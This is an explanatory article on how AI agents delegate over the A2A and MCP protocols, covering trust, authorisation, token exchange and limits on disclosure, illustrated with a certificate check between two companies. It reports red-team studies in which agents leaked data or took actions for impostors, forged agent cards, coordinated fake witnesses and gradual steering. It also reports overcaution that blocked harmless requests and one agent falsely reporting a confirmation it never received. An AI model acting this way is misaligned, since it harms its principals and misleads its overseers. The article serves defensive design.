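# Trust, permissions and the disclosure of secrets when AI agents delegate to one another

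## How agents delegate work to other agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and exchanging messages. A tool is any software the model can run by writing a request in an agreed form. Examples are a calendar search, a database query and a program that restarts a server. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools can only suggest steps, which the user then carries out one by one. Because an agent can take those steps itself, it matters whom it acts for. That person or organisation is the agent's principal, who supplies the instructions and usually the credentials for the systems behind the tools.

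An agent usually delegates when its own tools cannot do part of a task. For example, an agent that plans deliveries cannot see a supplier's stock, but the supplier may have an agent that can. The agent that asks is the requesting agent, and the one that receives the request is the peer agent. The peer agent has its own data and tools and often answers to a different principal. The names depend on which agent is making the request, not on which made contact first. If the supplier's agent asks a question about the customer, it is the requesting agent for that exchange, and the planning agent has to decide what to tell it.

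### The two protocols

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another, was published by Google in April 2025. Google later gave it to the Linux Foundation, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. The current version, 1.0, was frozen on 12 March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that an integration product still targeted 1.0.0 on 2 November. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or rejected. Messages carry the conversation, and an artifact is what the task produces. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A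 joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and it already runs in banking, supply chains and mobile phones. Backing is only a loose measure of use, however, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, put actual use at 5 of 22 AI firms in November.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to its tools. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, which publishes a description of the tool and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software calls the tool and gets a structured result back. Versions are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and the next is scheduled for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). The July version made the protocol stateless, meaning that every request carries what the server needs to interpret it. It removed protocol-level sessions, and a server that has to link one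 call to the next now issues an explicit handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, list of changes, 2026).

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how A2A and MCP can work together in one task. One agent asks another for help over A2A, and the second may then use MCP to reach its own databases and programs. The first agent does not see these MCP exchanges.

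### A certificate check between two companies

Suppose one company is about to launch a website on servers that a second company runs. The first company's release agent is working through the launch checklist, which includes confirming that the website's certificate will not expire before the launch. To confirm this, the release agent must ask the second company's operations agent.

A certificate is a public document that ties a name, here the website's address, to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs it, and it is valid only until a stated date. The server sends it to every visitor. If the date has passed, visitors see a security warning instead of the page, which is why the item is on the checklist.

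The public key has a matching private key, a very large number that only the server holds. At each connection, the server uses the private key to prove that it is the rightful holder of the certificate, without sending the key to anyone. Every visitor receives a copy of the certificate, so a copy is useless to a thief. But anyone who copies the private key can set up a server that browsers accept as the real site until the certificate expires or browsers start rejecting it. The private key, unlike the certificate, is therefore a secret in the strict sense, a value that gives power to whoever holds it.

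The operations agent has three tools, which let it list certificates, renew them, and read files on the servers. The release agent needs an expiry date and perhaps a renewal, but never the private key. The operations agent needs the file-reading tool for tasks such as checking a log or a configuration. On many servers the private key is also stored in an ordinary file, so the same tool can read it unless the operator has stored the key elsewhere or blocked the path.

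### From request to result

The human release manager tells the release agent to complete the checklist. The agent fetches the operations agent's card, finds certificate checks among the listed skills, presents its credentials and sends a message with the website's name and the launch date. The operations agent opens a task and calls its listing tool, which may well return every certificate on the account. The operations agent then picks out the website's certificate, puts its expiry date into an artifact and marks the task complete.

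The date falls four days before the launch, so the release agent asks for a renewal. Under A2A, a completed task cannot accept further messages, so the operations agent opens a second task in the same conversation, calls the renewal tool and returns the new date. The release agent marks the item as done and reports to the manager.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Release manager | The instruction and the final report | Most or all of the messages between the agents |
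| Release agent | The checklist, its own tools, the card, the task states, the dates | The operations agent's instructions, tools and full certificate list |
| Operations agent | The request, its own instructions, everything its tools return | What the manager actually asked for |
| Staff at the second company | Logs, where someone has set them up and reads them | The exchange as it happens, unless the agent stops for approval |

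A2A assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque. According to Ghumare, the caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This limits what the release agent can fetch for itself, but not what the operations agent writes in a message. Once a tool result is in the operations agent's context (the text the model works from), only that agent's judgement or a filter on its outgoing messages keeps the result from the release agent.

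The people involved see the least. End users typically get only the final, consolidated response, as the security company Palo Alto Networks points out in its research on A2A conversations. Its own demonstrations showed the traffic between two agents only because the researchers used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. A manager who reads that the certificate is valid until June cannot tell from that sentence whether the agents exchanged two messages or twenty.

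### Turns and sessions

Each message in such a conversation is a turn. A session is a conversation whose earlier turns remain available to the agents taking part. A language model retains no information between calls, so the software around it supplies the memory, usually by resending the earlier turns with each new message.

A2A marks a session with a context identifier. Agents should treat all tasks and messages that share an identifier as one conversation, and the A2A Project allows them to use it to keep history and to let new tasks inherit context from old ones. A MuleSoft product does this by loading the previous conversation into each new task when a caller reuses an identifier. The feature requires an authentication policy that resolves a stable user identity, which is sensible because one caller might otherwise continue another's conversation.

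Remembered context makes delegation practical. The release agent can ask for a renewal without repeating which website, certificate or launch it means, and the operations agent can ask a question halfway through and understand the answer. Without this context, agents could hardly do work that runs for hours or days.

But the operations agent canntake in only the useful part of the history. Everything in the context can affect what the model writes next, and a model cannot reliably tell a checked fact from the other party's unverified remark. If the agent accepts a passing claim about who approved what because nothing depends on it yet, the claim is still in the context several turns later, when a decision may depend on it. Gradual steering exploits this by moving an agent towards a disclosure or an action over several turns, each of which looks acceptable alone. In one Palo Alto Networks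 demonstration, a financial assistant delegated a request for market news to another agent and ended up disclosing its own configuration and its user's earlier conversation to that agent. The researchers found no flaw in A2A. They traced the problem to the trust that agents place in one another, which would affect any protocol that keeps a conversation going. They had not seen the technique used outside their own tests.

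The same problem arises with MCP, despite its stateless design. An MCP server may retain nothing between calls, but the results it returns still accumulate in the agent's context. The A2A standard permits contexts to expire and lets an agent's operator decide how long they last.

How much this matters depends partly on whether the two agents share a trust boundary. A trust boundary surrounds components run by one administrator, and messages inside it are trusted by default. Palo Alto Networks rates the risk from a hostile agent as lower when every participant is inside the same boundary, and A2A exists largely to let agents work across boundaries. The certificate check crosses one, since neither company controls the other's agent or can inspect it.

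Delegating only within one enterprise doesn't guarantee that data stays where it should. An O'Reilly article on delegation argues that many failures happen entirely inside one enterprise, where each step looks acceptable but the data still ends up somewhere nobody approved. The article uses constructed examples rather than counted incidents. A shared administrator makes a hostile participant less likely, but does little to stop a well-meaning one from passing on more than the task requires.

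### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who a party is, while authorisation establishes what that party may do or learn. When the release agent presents valid credentials, the second company knows only that it is dealing with the first company's release agent. The credentials don't establish whether this agent may learn the certificate's expiry date, order a renewal or see the rest of the list, each of which is a separate question.

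The A2A Project separates authentication from authorisation, which people confuse because a single login often seems to settle both. Servers must authenticate every request, and callers should verify the server by checking its certificate, the same kind of document that the release agent is asking about. Servers must also check authorisation on every operation, but each agent's operator defines the rules for that check. A2A can therefore deliver the release agent's request correctly even if the operator has written no rule about certificates. Bad credentials and insufficient permission produce different errors, and the error for insufficient permission must not reveal that a resource exists if the caller has no right to it.

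An agent may correctly identify the agent calling it and still not know which person made the request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, by engineers at the cloud data company Eon, reports that Eon put three of its specialist agents behind A2A and found that the protocol does not carry that person's identity. The engineers would choose A2A again, but a team that needs the person's identity has to add it. In the certificate check, the operations agent would know which company's agent is calling, but not whether the person behind it is the release manager or a contractor who left last month.

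Delegation also raises the question of who authorised each agent's access, which an O'Reilly article illustrates with an office example. An assistant has one agent summarise a financial report and another email the highlights. The logs show that one service called the next, but not who authorised the email agent to read the report. In most current set-ups, the article argues, nobody explicitly did. Its author is developing a standard to fill this gap, so he has an interest in the gap being large. But identity and authorisation are distinct regardless of his standard, because every agent in a chain can prove who it is while the chain as a whole does something no person agreed to.

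### Four decisions for the designer

Whoever sets up the operations agent must first decide whom it should believe, and about what. A valid credential or a signed agent card can be evidence that a message comes from the first company, but not that its content is true. A statement that the launch has moved forward or that a manager has approved a renewal needs its own evidence.

Delegating a task also involves granting authority. The release agent could receive a general right to use the operations agent, or only the right to ask about one website until the launch date and to request one renewal. The narrower grant takes more work to set up, for instance through a token exchange that swaps a broad credential for a limited one, but it gives the operations agent's tools specific limits to check, regardless of how the conversation has developed.

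Permission to look something up does not include permission to pass it on, so an agent has to decide separately what to reveal. The operations agent may have to read the whole certificate list to find one entry, but the release agent needs only one date from it. In trying to be helpful, the operations agent might add details nobody asked for, such as the names of other customers' websites, the folder layout on the server or the wording of an error message.

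The last decision is what the agent should be unable to access. The first three decisions depend, to varying degrees, on the agent or the people behind it judging a request correctly. An operations agent cannot hand over the private key if its file-reading tool cannot open it and no other tool returns it, even if the agent has misjudged everything else. It may still give away a customer list or renew a certificate for no reason.

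## Deciding whether to believe another agent

The operations agent in the certificate check works entirely from text. The second company's software can check some of that text, such as a credential, but for the rest the agent has only the sender's word. If the release agent writes that its manager has approved a renewal, the operations agent could consider the sender's name, its description of itself, a signature, the role it says it holds, how earlier dealings went, and what other agents say, though several of these prove much less than they seem to.

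### Names and self-descriptions

A display name proves almost nothing about who sent a message, because the sender usually chooses it. An identifier that the platform assigns is better evidence because the sender cannot change it, but it shows only that the same account is writing again.

An agent describes itself most fully in its agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider's name, login methods and signature are optional in the card. The agent's operator supplies everything in it, and Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties its contents to the software that is running. If a card lists certificate checks among an agent's skills, the agent can probably do them, but a copy of the card on someone else's server would look the same.

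A card can also influence the agent that reads it, because the card's text usually enters the model's context, where the model may treat part of a description as an instruction. Palo Alto Networks lists this as a threat to A2A and warns that a manipulated card could lead the agent to expose its context or credentials. The company gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would work on a current model. MCP tool descriptions have the same weakness. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat both the card's text and the address it gives for sending work as untrusted input. An operator with only a few partners could go further and show the model its own description of each one. Reviewing a partner's card once is not enough, since the partner can change it later.

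### What a signature proves

A2A has allowed signed cards since version 0.3, and version 1.0 standardized the signing procedure. The publisher's software rewrites the card in a canonical form, with one agreed order and spacing, so that two cards with the same content are identical byte for byte. It then signs that text with a private key. The reader's software fetches the card, produces the canonical form again and checks the signature using the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the content after signing, the check fails.

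Checking the signature on an agent's card protects the client when it has little else to rely on. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, explains that someone who tampers with an unsigned card could send calls to a different host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the real agent lacks. But both signing and checking are off in AG2 until a developer enables them. Under the A2A standard, publishers may sign their cards and clients should verify any signature they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a gateway software vendor. A client that wants the protection therefore has to reject unsigned cards from partners who normally sign.

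The client also needs a policy on whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys and what to do when a publisher revokes a key. Without that policy, a valid signature shows only that someone with a key signed the card. If the two companies exchanged keys when they agreed to work together, a valid signature shows that the card came from the first company and that nobody has altered it since.

A signed card proves its origin, which stops one agent from impersonating another. It doesn't prove good intent, because an attacker who takes over the first company's release agent inherits a valid card. Palo Alto Networks, which recommends signed cards, notes the same limitation. A signature also doesn't entitle an agent to data, because only the second company can decide who may see its certificate list, whatever the first company signs about its own agent.

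### Roles, past dealings and the word of others

Any sender can claim a role, such as auditor or administrator, in a message. The claim is evidence only when the operator has a separate list of who holds that role and can match the sender's credential to the list.

Past dealings are more informative, and models seem fairly good at using them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the most reliable of four peers from earlier exchanges. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On exam-style questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a much harder set, the stronger models stayed above 85%, while two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%.

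An agent's good record is evidence only about work of the same kind. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes a scenario in which a software change alters how well a partner handles one type of job, and the partner's results on another type are then no evidence of how well it handles the first. Similarly, a release agent that has always given correct launch dates has not shown that it reports approvals truthfully. A hostile agent can also behave well for several exchanges to build up trust.

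A third agent's word helps if that agent has its own source of information and answers to someone else. Two agents that agree because they read the same false message provide no more evidence than one.

### How readily models believe their peers

Palo Alto Networks, citing a study, wrote that agents are often designed to trust collaborating agents by default. The study is probably *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, which tested whether 18 models would run malicious software. Seventeen did so when a user asked directly, 15 when the request was in a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Three had refused when the request came from the user, the document or both.

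Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it complied once in up to 18 attempts, so their figure of 18 out of 18 counts vulnerable models and does not measure how often they complied. Most of the models also complied when no peer was involved, so only three provide evidence of a special trust in peers. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the calling agent sent, so some of the trust may have come from the design of the test system rather than from the models. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier.

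Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found a smaller effect in the more recent *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as fellow AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The rate for human peers was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no label. A meaningless division into blue and green groups also had an effect. Models switched in 16.4% of trials when the wrong majority came from their own group, but in only 4.2% when it came from the other.

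Adding a peer who gave the correct answer did not reliably help. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other, models went along with the majority in 21.4% of trials, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects and halved the baseline to 6.7%. Soffer and colleagues also found that labelling the peers as safety-aligned changed how often the models conformed overall, but the models still favoured their own group.

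These percentages should not be read as leak rates, because accepting a wrong answer to a quiz question is quite different from handing over data. Models also don't seem to always trust agents more than people. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) used games in which a player shows trust by sending money to a partner, and most of the agents, which ran on much older models, sent more to humans than to other agents. The 2026 results do support the claim that a label can sway a model even when the label is no evidence about the answer.

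### Impostors and false witnesses

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers probed live agents that had their own email accounts, chat access, files and lasting memory. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports eleven case studies of what went wrong, as well as several attempts that did not succeed. Most of the requests came from people rather than other agents. The set-up also gave untrusted parties direct access, which the agent software's security advice warns against. The study aimed to find failures, so it does not report how often they occurred.

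The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their principals, as long as nothing looked openly harmful. One agent gave a researcher who had no authority over it a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine messages. The agents refused a few requests that looked plainly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files.

A researcher impersonated an agent's principal by copying their display name. In a channel where the agent already knew the principal, it compared the permanent account identifiers, noticed the mismatch and refused. In a new private channel, it had no such history and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. There it followed the impostor's instructions to delete its own memory files and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the principal's permanent identifier into the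 agent's standing instructions, so that the check does not depend on the conversation history. This would work only on platforms that have such an identifier. Several researchers had tried impersonation and failed before one succeeded, which is a reason to be cautious about any short test that an agent passes.

Some of the resistance was sound. One agent refused to spread a harmful message to other agents and did not fall for text made to look like system commands, remarking that fake authority tags confer no authority. In another case, two agents rightly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their principal and said that an impostor had taken over the principal's accounts, but their way of checking was weak. They asked the same chat account that the email described as stolen, where a thief would have given them the same answer, and then took each other's agreement as further support.

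Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested what happens when an attacker anticipates that agents will look for corroboration. The test ran on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. Three accounts under one controller approached agents about an audit that did not exist, and each account vouched for the other two. The accounts had official-sounding names, but anyone could have registered them.

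Many agents disclosed private interaction data. One named five agents or people it had exchanged messages with and summarised each conversation, and another added text from the attacker to its own instructions. Their principals knew nothing about it. The result is uncomfortable because these agents had looked for confirmation, as a careful person might, and had found it in accounts that the attacker controlled. Some agents refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential." Microsoft Research does not say how many agents disclosed data and how many refused. The platform ran a mixture of models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, so the test shows that this failure happens but not how common it would be today.

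Agents sometimes influenced one another for the better. On the Microsoft platform, one agent's post about privacy became popular, and others later echoed it when refusing attacks that had worked before. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent warned another that a researcher seemed to be probing their file systems, and the second agent agreed to stop complying. But the researchers found no lasting record of that decision in the second agent's memory, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

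### What distrust costs

An obvious response is to tell the agent to be suspicious of everyone. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using OpenAI models from 2024 that are now outdated. They simulated a laboratory run by seven agents, sent a harmful instruction to one of them and recorded how often the group avoided carrying it out. In a separate experiment, they counted how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. Some agents received a general warning in their instructions, while others received a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message.

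| Defence (average of five models) | Harmful outcome avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to be alert | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to be alert and tell other agents | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and telling other agents | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings improved robustness by about 11 percentage points and reduced cooperation by 26 to 35 points. For one version of GPT-4o, the warning that instructed it to tell other agents cut its acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. The false memories did not reduce cooperation on average. Peigné and colleagues therefore showed that a general warning is a poor way to improve security, but not that better security must reduce cooperation. One plausible explanation is that an example helps the model recognize a malicious message, while a warning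 makes it more likely to reject anything odd. The attacks were simple and all had the same goal, so the numbers may not hold in other settings or for newer models.

For recent models, the better evidence concerns needless checking. Chu and Huang tested seven models in 324 scenarios where a partner might make mistakes and safeguards had a cost. A check is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve later decisions by more than it costs. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. In 32 scenarios, no initial check was worthwhile, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless checks across all models, 61 would have brought no benefit even if they had cost nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

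Too much caution can also make a task fail. In the team game of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents could pay to verify their teammates. The agent that never came to trust anyone lost every scenario with adversity, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. The agent that trusted fastest won all of those scenarios. But the game's rules punished delay, and the partners in Chu and Huang's main tests were unreliable rather than hostile. When a secret could get out, a mistake can do far more harm than a slow answer, and nobody can undo it.

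*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites work which found that more trust between agents improved task success but also increased the exposure of data the task didn't require. An operator who gives each peer a single level of trust therefore has to accept either less task success or more exposure. It is better to decide whether to believe each claim separately, because most claims in a routine exchange do little damage if they are false.

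### Which claims need proof from outside the conversation

A workable rule for the certificate check is to require outside proof of any claim that, if believed, would lead the operations agent to reveal or do something it would otherwise refuse. The proof must come from a source the requesting agent can neither alter nor choose, such as a record in the second company's own systems or a named person whom staff reach through contact details already on file. This rules out a document attached to the message or another agent that the release agent recommends.

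| Claim by the release agent | Harm if it is false | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| The launch is on a certain date | The answer is of no use to the release agent | None, while the date serves only for comparison |
| It works for the first company | A stranger could order renewals | A valid credential, checked on every request |
| The website belongs to the first company | Another customer's certificate could be affected | The second company's customer records |
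| A manager has approved the renewal | A needless renewal | An approval on record with the second company |
| It now also acts for the security team | Access to files or to the full certificate list | A new grant from the second company's administrator |
| Another agent can confirm any of this | A false claim looks better supported | Whatever the original claim needed |

The operations agent needs very little proof before sharing the expiry date. The date is public, so an impostor would gain nothing by obtaining it, and the agent has no reason to question the explanation given for the request beyond the usual authentication.

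The proof a claim needs can change during a conversation. The operations agent can accept the launch date without checking it as long as it only compares that date with the expiry date. If the release agent later gives the same date as a reason to renew without approval, the operations agent has to verify it. No claim, however well proven, justifies releasing the private key.

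## Deciding how much authority passes with a task

Even if the operations agent believes only true claims, it can do damage by carrying out a request with more authority than the requester has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to record usage statistics by writing in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. One user gave the billing file's name for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

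The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output. It had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for each file. A program is a confused deputy when it has more authority than its caller and the caller can lead it to use that authority for the caller's purposes.

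Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare kept adding rules until the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. New permissions made secure programs vulnerable, and new restrictions stopped legitimate ones from working. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has none for the billing file cannot give it one.

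The operations agent is in the same position as the compiler, because its tools work for every customer of the second company while each requesting agent acts for only one. A language model makes the problem worse because it chooses the tool and the arguments itself. Tymshare's user had to know the name of the billing file, but a requesting agent can cause a leak by asking an ordinary question that the operations agent answers too fully.

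### Three ways to give an agent authority

The quickest way to set up the operations agent is to give it a standing account, with a password or key that works for every request. Every request then reaches the certificate tool under the same account, whether it came from the release agent, another customer or the second company's own staff, so the tool cannot apply different limits to each. *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, adds that static keys give broad access to a service and work for anyone who obtains a copy.

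Alternatively, the agent can log in with the user's credentials. This removes the extra authority that makes a confused deputy dangerous, since the agent can do only what the user can. But the agent gets all of the user's authority, so one asked by a release manager to check a single date may also be able to cancel the hosting contract. NIST reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents, and objects that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for what the agent does. The arrangement is worse between two companies, because the first company would have to give its manager's password to software it does not control.

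A limited grant avoids both problems. It names the user and the agent acting for them, and specifies what the agent may do, at which service and until when. The certificate tool can apply the user's limits to the request, and the log can record both names. But the grant protects very little if the agent also has a standing account to fall back on. Similarly, Hardy noticed that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up worse for having both.

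### How token exchange works

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without that person's password. The program presents an access token, a string that the service can check and that usually expires. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which engineers know as RFC 8693, define how a program swaps one token for another. In the certificate check, the exchange could work like this:

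1. The release manager signs in at the first company and receives a token that names the manager. The release agent has a token of its own.
2. The release agent sends both tokens to the second company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens for the company's services. The manager's token goes in the subject field, which identifies the person the request is for. The agent's token goes in the actor field, which identifies the party that will use the new token. The agent also names the service it wants to reach and the scope it wants.
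3. The server validates both tokens and applies the second company's policy. The manager's token can include a "may_act" field naming who may act for the manager, which the server can compare with the agent's identity.
4. The server issues a new token with the manager as its subject and the release agent as its current actor. The token also carries a scope, an expiry time and the name of the service that may accept it.
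5. The release agent sends the new token to the operations agent along with its request.
6. The operations agent exchanges that token for another that works only at the certificate service. The manager is still the subject, the operations agent is now the current actor, and the release agent appears as an earlier actor.

Each hand-off can narrow the grant. The release agent might send a token that covers lookups and one renewal. The operations agent might then obtain a token for the certificate service that covers only a lookup, because the current step needs nothing more.

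The standard permits this narrowing but does not require it, and it leaves other decisions to the operator. The second company must choose whether to accept the first company's tokens. If a program sends a subject token without an actor token, the agent impersonates the user, and the service cannot tell them apart. Even when the program sends both tokens, the server decides whether the new token names both the user and the agent. A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service, so requesting one service at a time is safer. The server should also require the requesting program to authenticate, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. Binding each token to its holder reduces that risk further.

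A service that receives a token may consider the token's subject, scope and current actor, but Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only. When the operations agent presents its token, the certificate service therefore can't use the release agent's involvement as a reason to refuse a request. To narrow the authority, the authorisation server has to build the release agent's limits into the scope when it exchanges the token, and in a long chain of agents it has to do so at every step.

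An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the first company cancels the manager's token, tokens derived from it may keep working until they expire, unless the operator has arranged to cancel them too. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one example token in the standard lasts only a minute.

### Which limits apply to a request

The authorisation server still needs a rule for what to put in the grant. Whatever an agent does or releases for a requester should lie in the intersection of four sets:

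allowed = U ∩ R ∩ P ∩ T

U, R and P are what the user, the requesting agent and the peer agent may each do or learn, and T is what the task allows. An action or piece of information is permitted only if all four include it. The second company decides what U includes for its own data, regardless of the manager's rank at the first company.

| Item | Release manager (U) | Release agent (R) | Operations agent (P) | Task (T) | Result |
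|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for the launch website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Renewal of that certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once, if approved | Renew once |
| Expiry dates for the first company's other websites | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Withhold |
| Cancelling the hosting contract | Yes | No | No | No | Refuse |
| Another customer's certificate details | No | No | Yes | No | Withhold |
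| The private key | No | No | Yes, if its file tool can open the file | No | Withhold |

With a standing account, the tool can check only the operations agent's column, which would let through another customer's details and possibly the private key. With the manager's full credentials, the tool can check only the manager's column, which would let an agent cancel the hosting contract. In everyday use, most of the limits come from the task column. For example, the first company may see the expiry dates for all its own websites, but a launch checklist for one website is no reason to send them.

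### Reading more than the requester may see

A peer agent may read more than the requester is entitled to, provided it releases only the permitted part. If the rule also applied to what the peer agent reads, the operations agent could not search the full certificate list for one entry. What a peer agent reads must stay within the overlap between its own permissions and the needs of the task (P ∩ T), and what it releases must stay within all four sets.

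The requester must also be allowed to know the answer itself. A short reply that no certificate on a shared server expires before March contains no names, but it tells the first company something about every other customer on that server. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask a related question about whether users may see answers that an agent has aggregated.

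Reading is best separated from releasing inside the tool. If the certificate tool searches the whole list and returns one entry, the operations agent cannot disclose the rest, but if the agent receives the whole list and picks out the entry itself, the separation depends on the agent's judgement.

### A leak without an attacker

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well agents make this separation when nothing enforces it. EAIR is a toolkit that simulates office work divided among several agents. In its delegation test, an employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question, such as one about a project's budget. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it delegates the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist's tool returns the full record, although the employee is allowed to see only the public fields.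 The employee never asks for private data, and there is no attacker.

The test had nine task instances, with three wordings of the question for each department. Four protected fields in every record contained a unique marker string so the researchers could trace the data through the conversation. To catch paraphrases, a language model also judged each answer and quoted its evidence.

Ma and colleagues built six conditions into the test that they could vary:

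- whether the employee's identity and permissions travel with the request
- whether the specialist's instructions present the assistant as a trusted colleague
- whether the tool applies access rules to each field
- whether the specialist aims for a complete answer or only for what the requester needs
- whether the protected fields are relevant to the question
- whether the specialist can ask who the requester is and what that person may see

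In the main runs, the first five settings were fixed in the riskier position and the channel for asking was left open. Restricted data reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%), with nine runs per model.

| Model | Runs in which restricted data reached the employee |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 397B, Mistral Large 3 | 9 of 9 each |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, Kimi K2.6 | 8 of 9 each |
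| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 9 |

Nine runs are too few to rank the models with confidence, and the test included no models from Anthropic or Google. Llama's low figure may not mean that it is better at withholding secrets. In one Llama run that leaked nothing, the specialist returned a meaningless fragment, but the assistant still told the employee that human resources had confirmed a colleague's transfer.

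The specialists withheld some data. Salary data never reached the employee in the 30 human resources runs, but performance ratings did in 21. The status of a security incident reached the employee in 27 of the 30 security runs. The models seem to have treated pay as private in general without working out what this employee was allowed to see. The assistants rarely stopped a disclosure, passing on restricted data in 70 of the 73 runs in which specialists disclosed it.

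The channel for asking about the requester made no difference either. Specialists used it in only six runs, always after they had read the record, and asked only business questions such as which fiscal year applied. The replies also included the employee's identity and permissions, which the specialists had not asked for, and no specialist acted on that information. Giving a model this information may therefore do little, at least when it arrives late and the model did not ask for it.

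A filter that looked only for exact copies of the marker strings would have missed more than half of the leaks. The specialists often paraphrased, so the exact strings appeared in only 32 of the 90 final answers.

The main runs cannot show whether access rules or passing on the employee's identity would have reduced disclosure, because both were turned off. But Ma and colleagues tested one repair that included identity. Every hand-off had to contain the employee's identity, the subject of the question, the question itself and a list of the fields the employee was allowed to see. Software took the identity and the list from trusted records and rejected incomplete hand-offs, and the specialist was instructed to keep to the list. No restricted data reached the employee in 20 runs.

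That result is encouraging but limited. The repair was tested on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the main runs, so its behaviour before and after the repair can't be compared directly. With only 20 runs, the true leak rate could be as high as 16%. In at least one run, the software rejected all three of the assistant's attempts to delegate, and the assistant answered from the public directory. Nothing leaked in that case because the specialist never received a valid request. All 20 runs were counted as answering the question, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to count.

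The test's design also suggests that access rules depend on identity. If a request arrives without a trusted identity, EAIR's field-level access rule refuses the whole request instead of filtering the record, because the tool has no requester whose permissions it can apply.

### Permissions for the certificate check

The second company can now write down what the operations agent may do for the release agent. The time limits and numbers of uses below are examples.

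| Tool | Argument limits | Returned fields | Expiry time | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List certificates | The launch website only | Website name, expiry date | The time of the launch | 10 |
| Renew a certificate | The launch website only, with an approval on record at the second company | Success or failure, new expiry date | 24 hours after the approval | 1 |
| Read files | None permitted | None | No grant | 0 |

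Software in front of the tools should check every call against this table and take the website's name from the grant, not from the conversation. Then, even if the release agent persuades the operations agent that it needs the full certificate list, the operations agent can make every call to the listing tool that the grant allows and still get only one entry.

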